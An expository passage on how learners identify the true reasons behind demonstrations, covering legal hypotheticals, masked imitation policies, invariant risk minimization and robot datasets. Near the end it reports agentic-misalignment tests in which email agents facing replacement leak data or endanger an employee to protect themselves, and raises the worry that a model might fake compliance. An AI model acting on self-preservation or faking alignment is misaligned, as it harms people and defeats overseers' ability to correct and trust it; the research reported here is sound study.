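A hypothetical changes a fact, rather than reversing the rule as Wambaugh's test does, to check whether the result should change too. In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that made up hypotheticals about trade secrets. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006) explain in *Case-based reasoning and law* that HYPO relied on "dimensions", facts that strengthen one side's claim as they vary. For example, the more often a company has disclosed its secret, the weaker its claim that someone stole it.

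HYPO analyzed a dispute and then varied it along these dimensions. It could make a case stronger or weaker, push it to an extreme, or turn it into a near miss, among other changes (Rissland and Ashley, 1986, *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device*). It also retrieved real precedents and built three-step arguments from them, with a point, a counterpoint and a rebuttal. A later program, CATO, used simpler factors like those in Horty's model. In a controlled experiment, it taught students the basic skills of arguing from cases as well as an accomplished human instructor did.

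HYPO could select which facts to vary only because people had given it a list of dimensions and the side each one favored, and a model learning to drive from camera images has no such list.

### Training every candidate at once

De Haan and colleagues proposed remedying causal confusion by searching through the candidate sets of features. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ sets, usually too many to train a separate model for each, so they trained a single network that could act using any of them.

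They wrote each candidate set as a mask $G$, a list of $n$ ones and zeros, with a one for every feature the model may use. The network's input is

$$[X \odot G,\; G],$$

where $X$ is the list of features and $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its entry in the mask. Features outside the set become zero. The network also receives the mask itself, so it can tell a hidden feature from one whose value really is zero. During training, the mask changes at random and the network learns to predict the expert's action from whatever remains visible. Afterwards, an engineer can choose any mask and get a policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, that uses only those features.

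In the driving example, one mask gives a policy that brakes for pedestrians and another gives a policy that brakes for the dashboard light. To choose between them, the engineer can ask the expert:

1. She lets the policies drive, with masks picked at random, and collects the situations they get into.
2. She measures how much the policies disagree about what to do in each situation.
3. She asks the expert what to do in the situations where they disagree most.
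4. She scores masks by how well their policies predict the expert's answers, trying promising masks more often, and keeps the best.

If no expert is available, she can run a masked policy on the whole task and use the total reward as the mask's score. She then repeats this with other masks.

Neither version has to test all $2^n$ masks. Each assumes that a mask's score is roughly

$$b + w_1G_1 + w_2G_2 + \dots + w_nG_n,$$

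with one weight $w_i$ for each feature. The engineer estimates the weights from the masks she has tried, and the final mask keeps the features that raise the score.

### One question about the brake light

Six feature sets in the brake-light table fit the recordings, but their policies differ on the fifth scene, with a pedestrian on a dry road and the light off, so the engineer asks the driver about that scene.

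The driver says she would brake. Her answer eliminates the light alone and the light with the wet road. All four remaining sets include the pedestrian, which is now the only feature that fits by itself.

This answer doesn't prove the light is irrelevant, because the driver might brake for a pedestrian *or* for a light that is already on. To rule that out, the engineer would have to ask about an empty road with the light on. But even without asking, a car that bases its braking on the pedestrian alone will stop for people.

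### How many questions it took

The usual alternative is DAgger, which also queries the expert but doesn't search for causes. The imitator acts, the expert says what she would have done in the situations it reached, and the imitator trains again with her answers added to the data. A car that ignored pedestrians would soon produce many scenes like the fifth, and DAgger would eventually correct it, but the expert would also have to answer queries about many scenes of empty road.

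De Haan and colleagues compared the methods on the tasks to which they had added the expert's previous action. On MountainCar and Hopper, the method that queried the expert identified the true causes. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards. In one MountainCar test, the mask method used 20 queries.

The version that used rewards did better still. It also found the true causes on both tasks and, after tens of attempts, came close to a model that had never received the previous action. GAIL, a method that trains an imitator to match the expert's behavior over whole attempts, needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well on Hopper. On the Atari games, the reward version fully made up for the harm caused by the added symbol in Pong and UpNDown and helped in Enduro, but querying the expert didn't work. The researchers attribute this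 to agreement with an expert being only a rough guide to scoring well.

These results strongly support changing features over collecting more recordings of the same kind, at least when researchers planted the nuisance feature. However, the reward version finds the features a policy needs to score well, which match the demonstrator's reasons only if she acted well and the reward measures what she cared about. Similarly, a court that asks which rule would work best may choose a good rule without learning what an earlier court decided.

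### Gaze and markers

Answering questions takes an expert's time, so some researchers record where she looks while she demonstrates. In *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), an eye tracker recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of play across 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. The researchers marked each gaze point as a blurred spot on the image and added fainter spots for where the person looked just before and just after. They then trained a network to predict the person's actions and penalized it when its internal activity was concentrated in parts of the image where the person wasn't looking. The trained network doesn't need an eye tracker.

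This improved scores by an average of 13.0% across the games compared with ordinary cloning. When the screen also showed the previous action, as in the 2019 experiments, the improvement was 27.1%. But in 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained model with the misleading symbol still scored lower than ordinary cloning without it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem. A person's gaze can show which part of the screen matters, but not whether the model should use the present picture or the previous one.

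A demonstrator can also mark the important objects beforehand. *RECON* (Ramirez Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2024) used small beacons that report their position, like the tags people attach to keys. In the main test, a robot arm had to put toast on a blue plate and ignore a red bowl. The teacher put a beacon by the plate, and the robot trained both to copy her movements and to extract information from the camera image that would predict the beacon's position. She removed the beacon after the demonstrations.

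With four demonstrations, the robot trained with beacons learned to follow the plate, while a robot trained without them also responded to the bowl's position. The robot without beacons needed more than six demonstrations to do about as well. A demonstration took 16.6 seconds and attaching a beacon took 2.3, so teaching took about 75 seconds in total with beacons and at least 100 without. In *CIVIL* (2025), which combined markers with spoken or written language, people needed less than 15 seconds to mark the objects for making coffee.

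Markers are quick to use because the teacher already knows what matters. They work better for plates than for reasons like "the light has turned red" or "nobody is in the way", which have no object to attach a beacon to.

### Asking in words

Language can express more of these reasons. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model a person's instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and had it mark which of 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant. It then trained a second model to score the robot's movements, with a penalty if changing an irrelevant number changed the score. An earlier method that used the instruction but didn't mark which numbers were relevant needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform comparably.

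People often leave out what they mean, though. If someone says only "Stay away", the language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path to infer what they were avoiding. It recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. Even with clear instructions, about 21% of the numbers it marked as relevant were irrelevant. With ambiguous instructions, 47% were irrelevant, and comparing the demonstration with the shortest path reduced this to about 30%.

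A robot can also ask about features it is unsure of. Suppose someone carries a mug past a laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the mug upright to control the distance. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, says which one it is uncertain about, and requests new demonstrations that focus on it.

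Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations improved its choices by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst available movements. Demonstrations given without guidance made its choices worse by 0.018. The gain also depended on telling the learning program which feature each set of demonstrations was about. Without that information, even the demonstrations that followed a named feature made the robot's choices slightly worse. This is encouraging but weak evidence that naming a feature improves what people demonstrate.

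The same team's later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the new demonstrations with choices between two movements. If the robot is unsure how far to stay from people, it shows two paths that differ in that distance, and the person picks one. In simulation, starting from the information the robot had already identified as missing gave results 13.0% better after five questions than the standard way of choosing them, and up to 30.8% better in the most favorable setup.

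Another twelve people then answered ten questions per task. Targeting the questions and naming the uncertain feature each helped, and the two worked best together. In this study the researchers told the robot which features it had failed to learn, so the results don't include errors it might have made in identifying them itself. But simulated people who looked only at the named feature gave no information about how to balance it against the others, and one real participant wasn't sure how much priority to give it.

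### Two causes that hide each other

Changing one feature at a time can miss a cause, as with the driver who would stop for either a red light or a pedestrian. The engineer can also miss a cause by starting from an empty road and adding features one at a time, if the driver acts only when two features occur together.

| Scene | Either feature is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| both features | acts | acts |
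| one feature | acts | does nothing |
| neither feature | does nothing | does nothing |

Removing features one at a time from the full scene reveals the causes in the right-hand column but misses those in the middle. Adding them one at a time to the empty scene does the reverse. With ten features, doing both takes 22 questions, including one about the full scene and one about the empty one. But both tests miss the causes when a driver stops for either a red light at a junction or a child near the curb. Removing any one of those four features leaves the other pair intact, so she still stops, and adding any one to an empty scene gives her no reason to stop. Testing every combination of the ten features would reveal every cause, but it takes 1,024 questions.

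A practical reply is to vary several features together, as the 2019 method does with its masks. Suppose a mask scores 1 if its policy handles a crossing well and 0 if it doesn't. If the policy can manage with either of two features, the mask with neither scores 0 and the other three score 1. If the policy needs both features, only the mask with both scores 1. The weights that best fit the scores are ½ for each feature in both cases, so the method finds both causes but doesn't show how they combine. The network has to learn how they combine from the demonstrations, which may not contain a scene with only one of the two features.

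### Changes that are unsafe or impossible

The most informative scene may be too dangerous to create. De Haan and colleagues note that it may not be possible to put a human driver in the situations a half-trained car would reach. Scoring policies by reward avoids that problem but raises a worse one, because a policy that brakes only when the dashboard light is on would have to drive among pedestrians to be scored.

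Simulation is the obvious solution. Merker and colleagues showed people simulated movements because running arbitrary ones on a real arm is unsafe. A safety filter would have removed the bad movements, and a robot that learns only from acceptable movements tends to overrate the ones people would reject. The simulation still has to include whatever the person would react to in real life. For example, an engineer who leaves the sound of sirens out of a driving simulator won't discover that drivers pull over for them.

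Some features are also hard to change alone. When the justice in *Carney* imagined the motor home connected to water and electricity, the change made it more like a home and also less likely to be driven off with the evidence. If the right result changes, either difference could explain why. A better hypothetical would keep the motor home ready to leave but fill it with a family's belongings.

A machine must first identify the features in a camera image, because no single number in the image stands for "pedestrian". To test how much this matters, de Haan and colleagues mixed the three numbers describing MountainCar so that each contained a bit of position, speed and previous action. This lowered the reward after 20 expert queries from −140 to −165, where closer to zero is better. With 30 scored attempts, the reward fell less, from −137 to −145. For the Atari games, they first trained another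 network to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers that were meant to vary separately, which reduced performance somewhat.

People can also help supply the features. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model reads a person's correction and checks whether the robot's existing features cover it. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It can also remove features that the correction shows to be irrelevant.

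Stone's problem of choosing a level of generality remains. In the first study by Merker and colleagues, participants heard that the mug should stay away from electronics, but the robot's feature measured distance from the laptop. The two are equivalent when the laptop is the only electronic device on the table. A robot that had learned only about laptops might later carry coffee over a phone.

### When the person points at the wrong thing

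All of these shortcuts depend on people being able to indicate what matters to them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues admit that even an expert can look at something irrelevant. Participants in the mug study often misidentified the neglected feature when the robot showed them its behavior without naming the problem. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, warn that people can give wrong or uncertain replies when questions are hard to answer. Their robot therefore selects questions based on both how easy they are to answer and how much the answer would narrow the options.

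A learner can tolerate small mistakes in what a person indicates if it treats the indication as a hint. In a simulated test, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues put a beacon on the object next to the right one, and the robot still did better than with no beacon. But it did worse than with no beacon when they moved the beacon to a random object before each demonstration. Hwang and colleagues found that deleting every number a language model labeled irrelevant worked poorly, because some of those numbers were useful. Penalizing the robot for relying on them worked better, since the robot could still learn from the demonstrations to use a number that had been wrongly labeled.

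An engineer can also check a stated reason by changing the scene. If the driver says she brakes for the red light, the engineer can show her a green light with a pedestrian in the road. If she says she would brake there too, her first answer was incomplete, and the engineer has learned that she also brakes for pedestrians without asking her for another explanation.

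## Finding the reason by comparing many varied examples

An engineer who can't question the driver or restage the scene still has her recordings, and she may be able to find more elsewhere. Courts have long worked this way because they have to decide whatever cases people bring. The law professor Edward Levi described the process in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949).

One of his main examples concerns people injured by defective goods that someone else had bought. In the nineteenth century they could rarely sue the manufacturer, because its contract was with the buyer, but courts made an exception for things that were dangerous in themselves. In 1816 an English court held a man liable for sending a young servant to fetch a loaded gun, which she fired at a child. In 1852 a New York court held a manufacturer liable for labeling a jar of belladonna, a poison, as extract of dandelion.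 The jar had passed through two druggists before it reached the woman who fell ill.

Guns and poisons can do harm even when nothing is wrong with them, and for a while that looked like the reason for the exception, but later cases ruled it out. New York courts rejected claims over a saw's balance wheel that broke apart (1870) and a steam boiler that exploded (1873). But they held a builder liable in 1882 for a badly made scaffold, which would have been harmless if built properly, and a manufacturer liable in 1909 for an exploding coffee urn.

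In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a car's defective wooden wheel collapsed and injured the owner. Judge Cardozo held that a maker was liable to people other than the buyer for anything reasonably certain to endanger life if carelessly made, provided the maker knew that such people would use it without new tests. Courts had refused to impose this liability in two earlier cases, which Cardozo explained by facts that had seemed minor. The buyer of the balance wheel had known about the defect, and the buyer of the boiler had tested it himself.

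More cases about guns would not have shown any of this. The scaffold and the urn were informative because they shared one feature with the gun, the danger from carelessness, and lacked most of the gun's other features. But Levi thought the rule changed as judges applied it, rather than having been there all along for the courts to uncover. A driver's reason for a past braking decision can't change in that way, so the engineer is at least looking for something fixed.

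### What should stay the same

Engineers apply this method by collecting demonstrations in several settings, which researchers call environments, and looking for a pattern that holds in all of them. An environment might be a city, a hospital or a camera position. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues for training models this way and compares it to seeking a second clinical opinion.

Let $u$ be the true cause of an action $a$, and let $v$ be an incidental feature. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, write the goal as

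$$P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u).$$

The left side is the chance that the trained model takes the action given both the cause and the incidental feature, and the right side is the chance given only the cause. If the two are equal, the model is invariant to the incidental feature.

The formula describes how the model should behave, but the recordings often break it. Suppose half of a driver's pictures contain a pedestrian. She brakes in 75% of those and in 25% of the rest, because she also reacts to things the camera misses. The dashboard light is faulty, but it matches what her foot is doing in 90% of pictures, whatever is on the road. When there is a pedestrian *and* the light is on, she is braking 96% of the time rather than 75%, because the light partly reveals her reactions to things outside the picture. An engineer who tested the formula on these recordings would wrongly conclude that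 the driver responds to the light.

A second car helps. The driver behaves exactly as before, but this car's light matches her braking in only 80% of pictures.

| What the learner knows | Chance she is braking, first car | Chance she is braking, second car |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50% | 50% |
| there is a pedestrian | 75% | 75% |
| the light is on | 90% | 80% |
| both | 96% | 92% |

Only the first two rows are the same in both cars, and a learner with no information is useless, so the pedestrian is the feature to keep. When the pictures from both cars are pooled, the light predicts braking 85% of the time and the pedestrian only 75%, so plain training would produce a model that relies mostly on the light. In a third car, where bad wiring makes the light match her braking in only 10% of pictures, a model that followed the light would be wrong 90% of the time, while one that followed the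 pedestrian would still be right 75% of the time.

This comparison requires knowing where each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that engineers commonly lose this information by shuffling all the data together before training. Splitting the shuffled data in two doesn't restore it, because both halves have the same mix of examples.

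### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues turned this comparison into a training method, usually called IRM. Nobody can check every set of features in a camera image, so IRM trains a network $\Phi$ to reduce each image to a summary, and a final step $w$ to turn the summary into a prediction. It looks for

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{with } w \text{ the best final step for } \Phi \text{ in every environment } e,$$

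where $R^e$ is the prediction error in environment $e$. If the summary includes the dashboard light, the best final step trusts it 90% in the first car and 80% in the second, so no single $w$ is best in both. If the summary includes only the pedestrian, the same $w$ works for both cars.

This version is very hard to compute. In practice, IRM adds a penalty to plain training:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_e R^e(\Phi) \; + \; \lambda \sum_e D_e^2, \qquad \text{where } D_e = \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,\Phi) \text{ at } w = 1.$$

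Here $\Phi$ gives the prediction directly, as a score, and $w$ is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the score to set how confident the prediction is. The slope $D_e$ measures how steeply the error in environment $e$ would change if $w$ moved away from 1, and the penalty is the sum of the squared slopes. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

A model that uses only the light and is 85% confident in it, the average for the two cars, is underconfident in the first car and overconfident in the second, so it would do better with the dial turned up in one and down in the other. With the usual measure of error for this kind of prediction, its penalty is 0.015 before multiplying by $\lambda$. A model that is 75% confident in the pedestrian has no penalty, because that confidence is correct in both cars. But its error, summed over the two cars, is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the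 light model. The pedestrian model therefore scores better under IRM only if $\lambda$ is more than about 19. If $\lambda$ is set too low, the result is much the same as with plain training.

The percentages in this example come from an experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues with handwritten digits. The model had to separate low digits from high ones, and a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The researchers colored the digits so that color matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Plain training scored 87.4% on the training images and 17.1% on the test. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. Shape alone allows at most 75%, so IRM achieved most of the possible accuracy without anyone specifying that color was the problem.

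Now suppose the dashboard light matches the driver's braking in 90% of pictures in *both* cars. The light is as stable as the pedestrian and predicts braking better, so IRM would rely on the light. A million more pictures from the same two cars would only make the percentages more precise. The problem is worse if an incidental feature accompanies the cause in every environment. If every pedestrian in the recordings is on a marked crossing, and every crossing has a pedestrian on it, no number of such recordings can show which one the driver brakes for.

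It is also unclear how many environments are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for simple linear models, but the number of environments it requires grows with the number of parameters in the model's summary. A large network would need impractically many, though two were enough for the colored digits.

### Imitating an expert in several environments

IRM treats each prediction separately, but an imitator's actions affect what it observes next. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, designed a method that takes this into account. It is meant for places like hospitals, where nobody can let a half-trained model loose or keep going back to the doctors with questions. The method assumes that each observation combines a *state*, which works the same way everywhere and is all the expert responds to, with *noise*,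 which behaves differently in each environment. Training has five parts:

1. One network extracts the state from each observation. A second network tries to guess the environment from the state, and the first adjusts to make the guesses as uncertain as possible.
2. A separate network for each environment extracts the noise. The state and noise, together with the expert's action, must be enough to predict the next observation.
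3. A penalty discourages the state and the noise from containing the same information.
4. The imitator learns to predict the expert's action from the state alone.
5. Another penalty discourages actions that would lead to observations unlike the expert's.

Bica and colleagues tried this on intensive-care records, using the model to predict when doctors would use a mechanical ventilator. They added nuisance features that matched the doctors' decision 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 80% in the test. Their method agreed with the doctors in 85.5% of cases, compared with 78.3% for behavioral cloning. Adding the IRM penalty to cloning raised its score only to 79.1%, and adding it to three other imitation methods lowered their scores. Their method also did best on simulated control tasks, where the IRM penalty generally didn't help and made training less stable.

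These results are encouraging, but the researchers planted the nuisance features, and the first part of the training has a drawback that such tests don't reveal. Suppose one city has far more pedestrians than another. The second network could then predict the city from the number of pedestrians, so training would push information about them out of the state, even though they are why the driver brakes. Bica and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the true causes are equally common in every environment. IRM doesn't need that assumption, but it does require the driver to respond to a pedestrian the same way in both cities, however many pedestrians there are.

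### Robots trained on many datasets

Open X-Embodiment is a public collection of more than a million robot demonstrations that many teams gathered separately. Engineers use it to train generalist policies, single models meant to handle many tasks and several kinds of robot. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three of these models to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

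Xing and colleagues suspected that the problem was how the demonstrations were distributed. To measure the variety within each part, they used existing networks to turn the first image of each demonstration into a list of numbers, and computed

$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\|x-y\|^2}\right]},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the lists for two randomly chosen demonstrations, and $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. The exponential is 1 for identical images and near 0 for very different ones. A part with one scene therefore scores 1, and a part with ten equally common, very different scenes scores about 10.

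A second measure, disparity, applies the same formula to pairs of images from different parts of the collection. Disparity divided by diversity measures how fragmented the collection is. The robot datasets were far less diverse than standard image datasets, and a plot of the images showed separate clusters with very little overlap.

The paper also works out why this matters. Take two equally large parts that share no object positions and no camera views. Within each part, position and view are unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the information that position and view share across the whole collection is

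$$\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of positions and views within the two parts, in bits. With one position and one view in each part, $C$ is 0 and the result is 1, so the view reveals the position exactly. With four of each, $C$ is 8 and the result is one third. But even then the view reveals which part a demonstration came from, and so rules out half the positions. More variety within the parts makes that clue less useful without removing it, whereas complete overlap between the parts removes it.

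In simulation, Xing and colleagues trained three models on two sets of demonstrations like these, then tested them with the views and positions swapped. With the most fragmented data, the models relied entirely on the camera view and never succeeded. Widening the range of views within each set, or bringing the two ranges closer together, made the models stop relying on this shortcut, and they began to succeed only after that. Adding object positions helped the two models that received written instructions but not the one that didn't.

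More variety can also make results worse. When the researchers increased the number of views from two to ten by giving each task its own view, so that each view identified a single task, one model's success on the swapped tests fell to zero. With two views, each view had only narrowed the task down to half the possibilities.

The team then trained a pretrained model, $\pi_0$, on a real robot arm, with one object always filmed from camera A and another always from camera B. When the cameras were swapped, the model succeeded in 20% of attempts. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised this to 75% and eliminated the shortcut behavior. The recordings still didn't show either original object from the other camera, so a model could have fitted them all by following the instruction for the third object and the camera for the other two. Training evidently led the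 model to the simpler rule of always following the instruction.

Engineers can also alter recordings they already have. Computer-generated images of each scene from the other camera raised success from 20% to 55%. In another test, swapping objects between images reduced a score for shortcut behavior from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

### Mixing real and synthetic recordings

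Tong and colleagues studied how many generated recordings to add. They built a video generator that changes the background or lighting of a demonstration but preserves the outlines of the movement, so the same action appears in many surroundings. They also proposed choosing the mixture before training, using what they call a signal-to-noise ratio. To calculate it, they find the direction in which the recordings' image features vary most, then divide the features' average along that direction by their spread.

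The table shows their results for a robot folding cloth. The robustness score rises when the model makes fewer errors in unfamiliar scenes and drops when it makes more errors in familiar ones.

| Synthetic recordings per 100 real ones | Signal-to-noise ratio | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.142 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.217 | 56.4 |
| 200 | 0.164 | 60.3 |
| 300 | 0.010 | 36.6 |
| 400 | 0.059 | 53.9 |
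| 500 | 0.145 | 41.5 |

The method picked 100, which was close to the best choice. Tong and colleagues interpret the drop at 300 as a point where too much synthetic data breaks up the learning signal, but robustness largely recovers at 400. The ratio is also almost identical for 0 and 500, where robustness is 0 and 41.5 respectively, so it looks like a rough guide at best. In the table, every mixture beat real recordings alone, but adding more synthetic data didn't steadily improve the result.

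In tests on real robots with a changed background, $\pi_0$ picked up a toy in 5% of attempts after training on real recordings alone, and in 85% after training on the chosen mixture. Another type of model went from 0% to 85%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

These gains depend on the engineer being right that backgrounds and lighting don't matter. Goodhart made a similar assumption when he treated the time and place of a case as immaterial unless the judge said otherwise. If a driver slows down at dusk because it is harder to see, changing daylight to dusk in the recordings while keeping her speed the same would teach the car to ignore a real reason to slow down.

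### Whether invariance training beats plain training

IRM has a poor record on standard tests. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped invent IRM, compared methods for coping with new environments on seven datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They found that carefully tuned plain training did as well as the best methods available. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports average scores of 63.3% for plain training and 61.6% for IRM on five datasets from the 2020 paper's benchmark, DomainBed.

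Plain training may do well on such tests because people usually label a picture by looking at it. Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated this, noting that the relation between picture and label then tends to be stable everywhere, which leaves less for IRM to fix. A driver's recordings differ from such pictures if they include effects of her own actions, such as the brake light coming on.

IRM also has weaknesses. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting where IRM chooses a model that does worse in new environments than one from plain training. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that a network can get around the method by summarizing each environment differently. If the two cars have different dashboards, for example, the summary can record "light on in the first car" and "light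 on in the second car" separately. A single final step can then treat one as 90% reliable and the other as 80% reliable, which satisfies IRM's requirement while still relying on the light.

Later work has mostly confirmed the poor record. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 result in which a better-tuned version of plain training beat all the recent methods on DomainBed. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reviews earlier work on text and reports that IRM improved little on plain training outside controlled conditions.

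The best case for IRM comes from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers created shortcuts in three text datasets, using three mechanisms, and made each shortcut stronger in one training environment than in the other. IRM beat plain training by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism when the shortcut was reversed in the test, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse when the shortcut still held. IRM also helped with an association that the researchers hadn't created, between gender and profession in written biographies, raising accuracy from 43% to 79% when that association was reversed.

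However, Grunenwald and colleagues trained only the last layer of a small language model, and a larger network trained in full could get around the penalty more easily. They also chose the environments so that the shortcut varied, even for the biographies. With identical environments, IRM reduces to plain training. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) also found that greater differences between environments helped IRM more than plain training, measured by accuracy on the worst-served group of examples.

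This weakens the main attraction of IRM, its ability to remove a shortcut nobody has identified. An engineer who collects recordings from several cities without a particular shortcut in mind has to hope that the misleading features vary from city to city. If she already suspects the brake light, she can cover it instead of relying on IRM.

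## Training a model on the reasons for its examples

A company that trains a language model can write down the reasons it wants the model to act on, so it doesn't have to rely on misleading features varying across its examples. Some developers publish a document for this purpose, called a model specification (spec) or a constitution. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes Claude's Constitution for its Claude models.

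Developers usually teach a model its spec through examples. They first pretrain a base model on a huge amount of ordinary text, so that it can continue any piece of writing. Then, in alignment fine-tuning, they train it on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec requires. The resulting model can behave well in conversation and still do harm in situations unlike the examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, suspected that the examples fit several principles, so the model could learn the wrong one.

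Their remedy adds a stage after pretraining and before fine-tuning on examples of the behavior. They generate many documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, and train the model on them as on any other text. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a press report on the study, mentions internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies among these documents.

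### Two explanations for one taste in cheese

Li and colleagues first tried this on examples they had made ambiguous on purpose. In a set of chat transcripts, an assistant preferred six cheeses that are more common in America, such as cream cheese, to six European ones, such as Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or just because they like the taste of those cheeses. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reused the same lists of cheeses.

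The researchers wrote two specs with the same preferences. One explained them by affordability and the other by American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small base model from Meta, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

They tested the two models on subjects the transcripts did not cover. The model with the affordability explanation consistently preferred cheaper and more accessible things in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The model with the American explanation agreed more often with pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training runs.

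Both models trained on the same cheese transcripts, so the transcripts can't account for the difference. Lawyers likewise needed the judges' reasoning, as well as the result, to choose between the two readings of *Whiston*.

To test whether the cheese transcripts mattered, Li and colleagues trained some models on the documents and general chat data but left out the transcripts. Those models applied the value to new subjects less reliably than models that had both the documents and the transcripts. So the transcripts strengthened the value, even though they couldn't have singled it out on their own. Perhaps a model that has learned to favor cream cheese is more likely to behave like the assistant described in the documents, who favors it for a reason.

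According to The Decoder, the documents also had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, and mentioning both in the same training data wasn't enough. Courts make a similar distinction between the reasoning a decision depends on (ratio) and incidental remarks (dicta).

### An email agent facing replacement

Cheese is a toy example, so Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. Anthropic had published tests in 2025 for what it called agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email) takes a harmful action to protect itself or its goals. In these tests, the model handles email for a fictional company and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can then prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The misalignment rate is how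 often it does so.

The fine-tuning examples were much simpler than the test, each with one user message and one reply. In the test, the model has to work through a long series of emails and tool calls, and it comes across the opportunity for harm without anyone mentioning it. To behave well, the model also has to accept its own replacement.

The spec for this experiment covered self-preservation in some depth. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model that knows only part of a situation shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

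Li and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning on examples that included written reasoning about the spec before each reply, an approach based on OpenAI's deliberative alignment. They tested two models from Alibaba.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| no extra training | 68% | 54% |
| examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| documents about the spec, then examples | 5% | 7% |

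The documents made a large difference to both models, especially Qwen2.5-32B. However, the written reasoning about a spec in the middle row also contains reasons, so the comparison is mostly between two ways of supplying reasons, and the middle row doesn't test examples without them.

Li and colleagues also left the written reasoning out of the examples. Models trained on the documents and these examples still did better than models trained only on examples with reasoning. This matters to developers who read a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions, because training the model directly on what its reasoning should look like may make that reasoning harder to trust.

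The models' reasoning during the test also changed. The Decoder reports that models not trained on the documents often excused harmful actions by citing self-preservation or urgency, or by playing down the consequences. After training on the documents, the models more often recognized a bias toward self-preservation and accepted human oversight.

The misalignment experiment tests the method less directly because it used models that had already learned to act as assistants. Replying to a reader's comment on *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that the document stage normally comes before any chat training, as it did in the cheese experiment, but that here they wanted to know whether the method would help models like those already in use. The reader had worried that a model with an established sense of itself might treat the documents as a description of what its developers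 want to see, and play along. The low misalignment rates don't rule this out, since a model that was playing along could also do well on the test.

### How much data the explanations save

Li and colleagues tested whether more examples could replace the documents. They varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). With every number of examples tested, models trained on the documents had lower misalignment rates than models trained without them.

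With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a comparable rate. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the examples had no written reasoning, and about 10 times fewer when they did. The largest set of examples was only 64 times the size of the smallest, so a 60-fold reduction is close to the most this experiment could have detected.

These figures leave out the 41 million tokens of documents. The saving would matter most if people had to write the examples by hand, but Claude wrote the responses, as de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) note in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*.

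The advantage also disappeared with the largest sets of examples that included written reasoning, where Qwen3-32B had a misalignment rate near zero whether or not it had trained on the documents. A model may be able to learn the reasons behind a spec from enough worked examples. The test may also have become too easy to show any remaining difference, which is why Li and colleagues call for harder ones. They did only one training run per setting in this part of the study, so the exact savings are uncertain.

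### Bare rules, reasons and more rules

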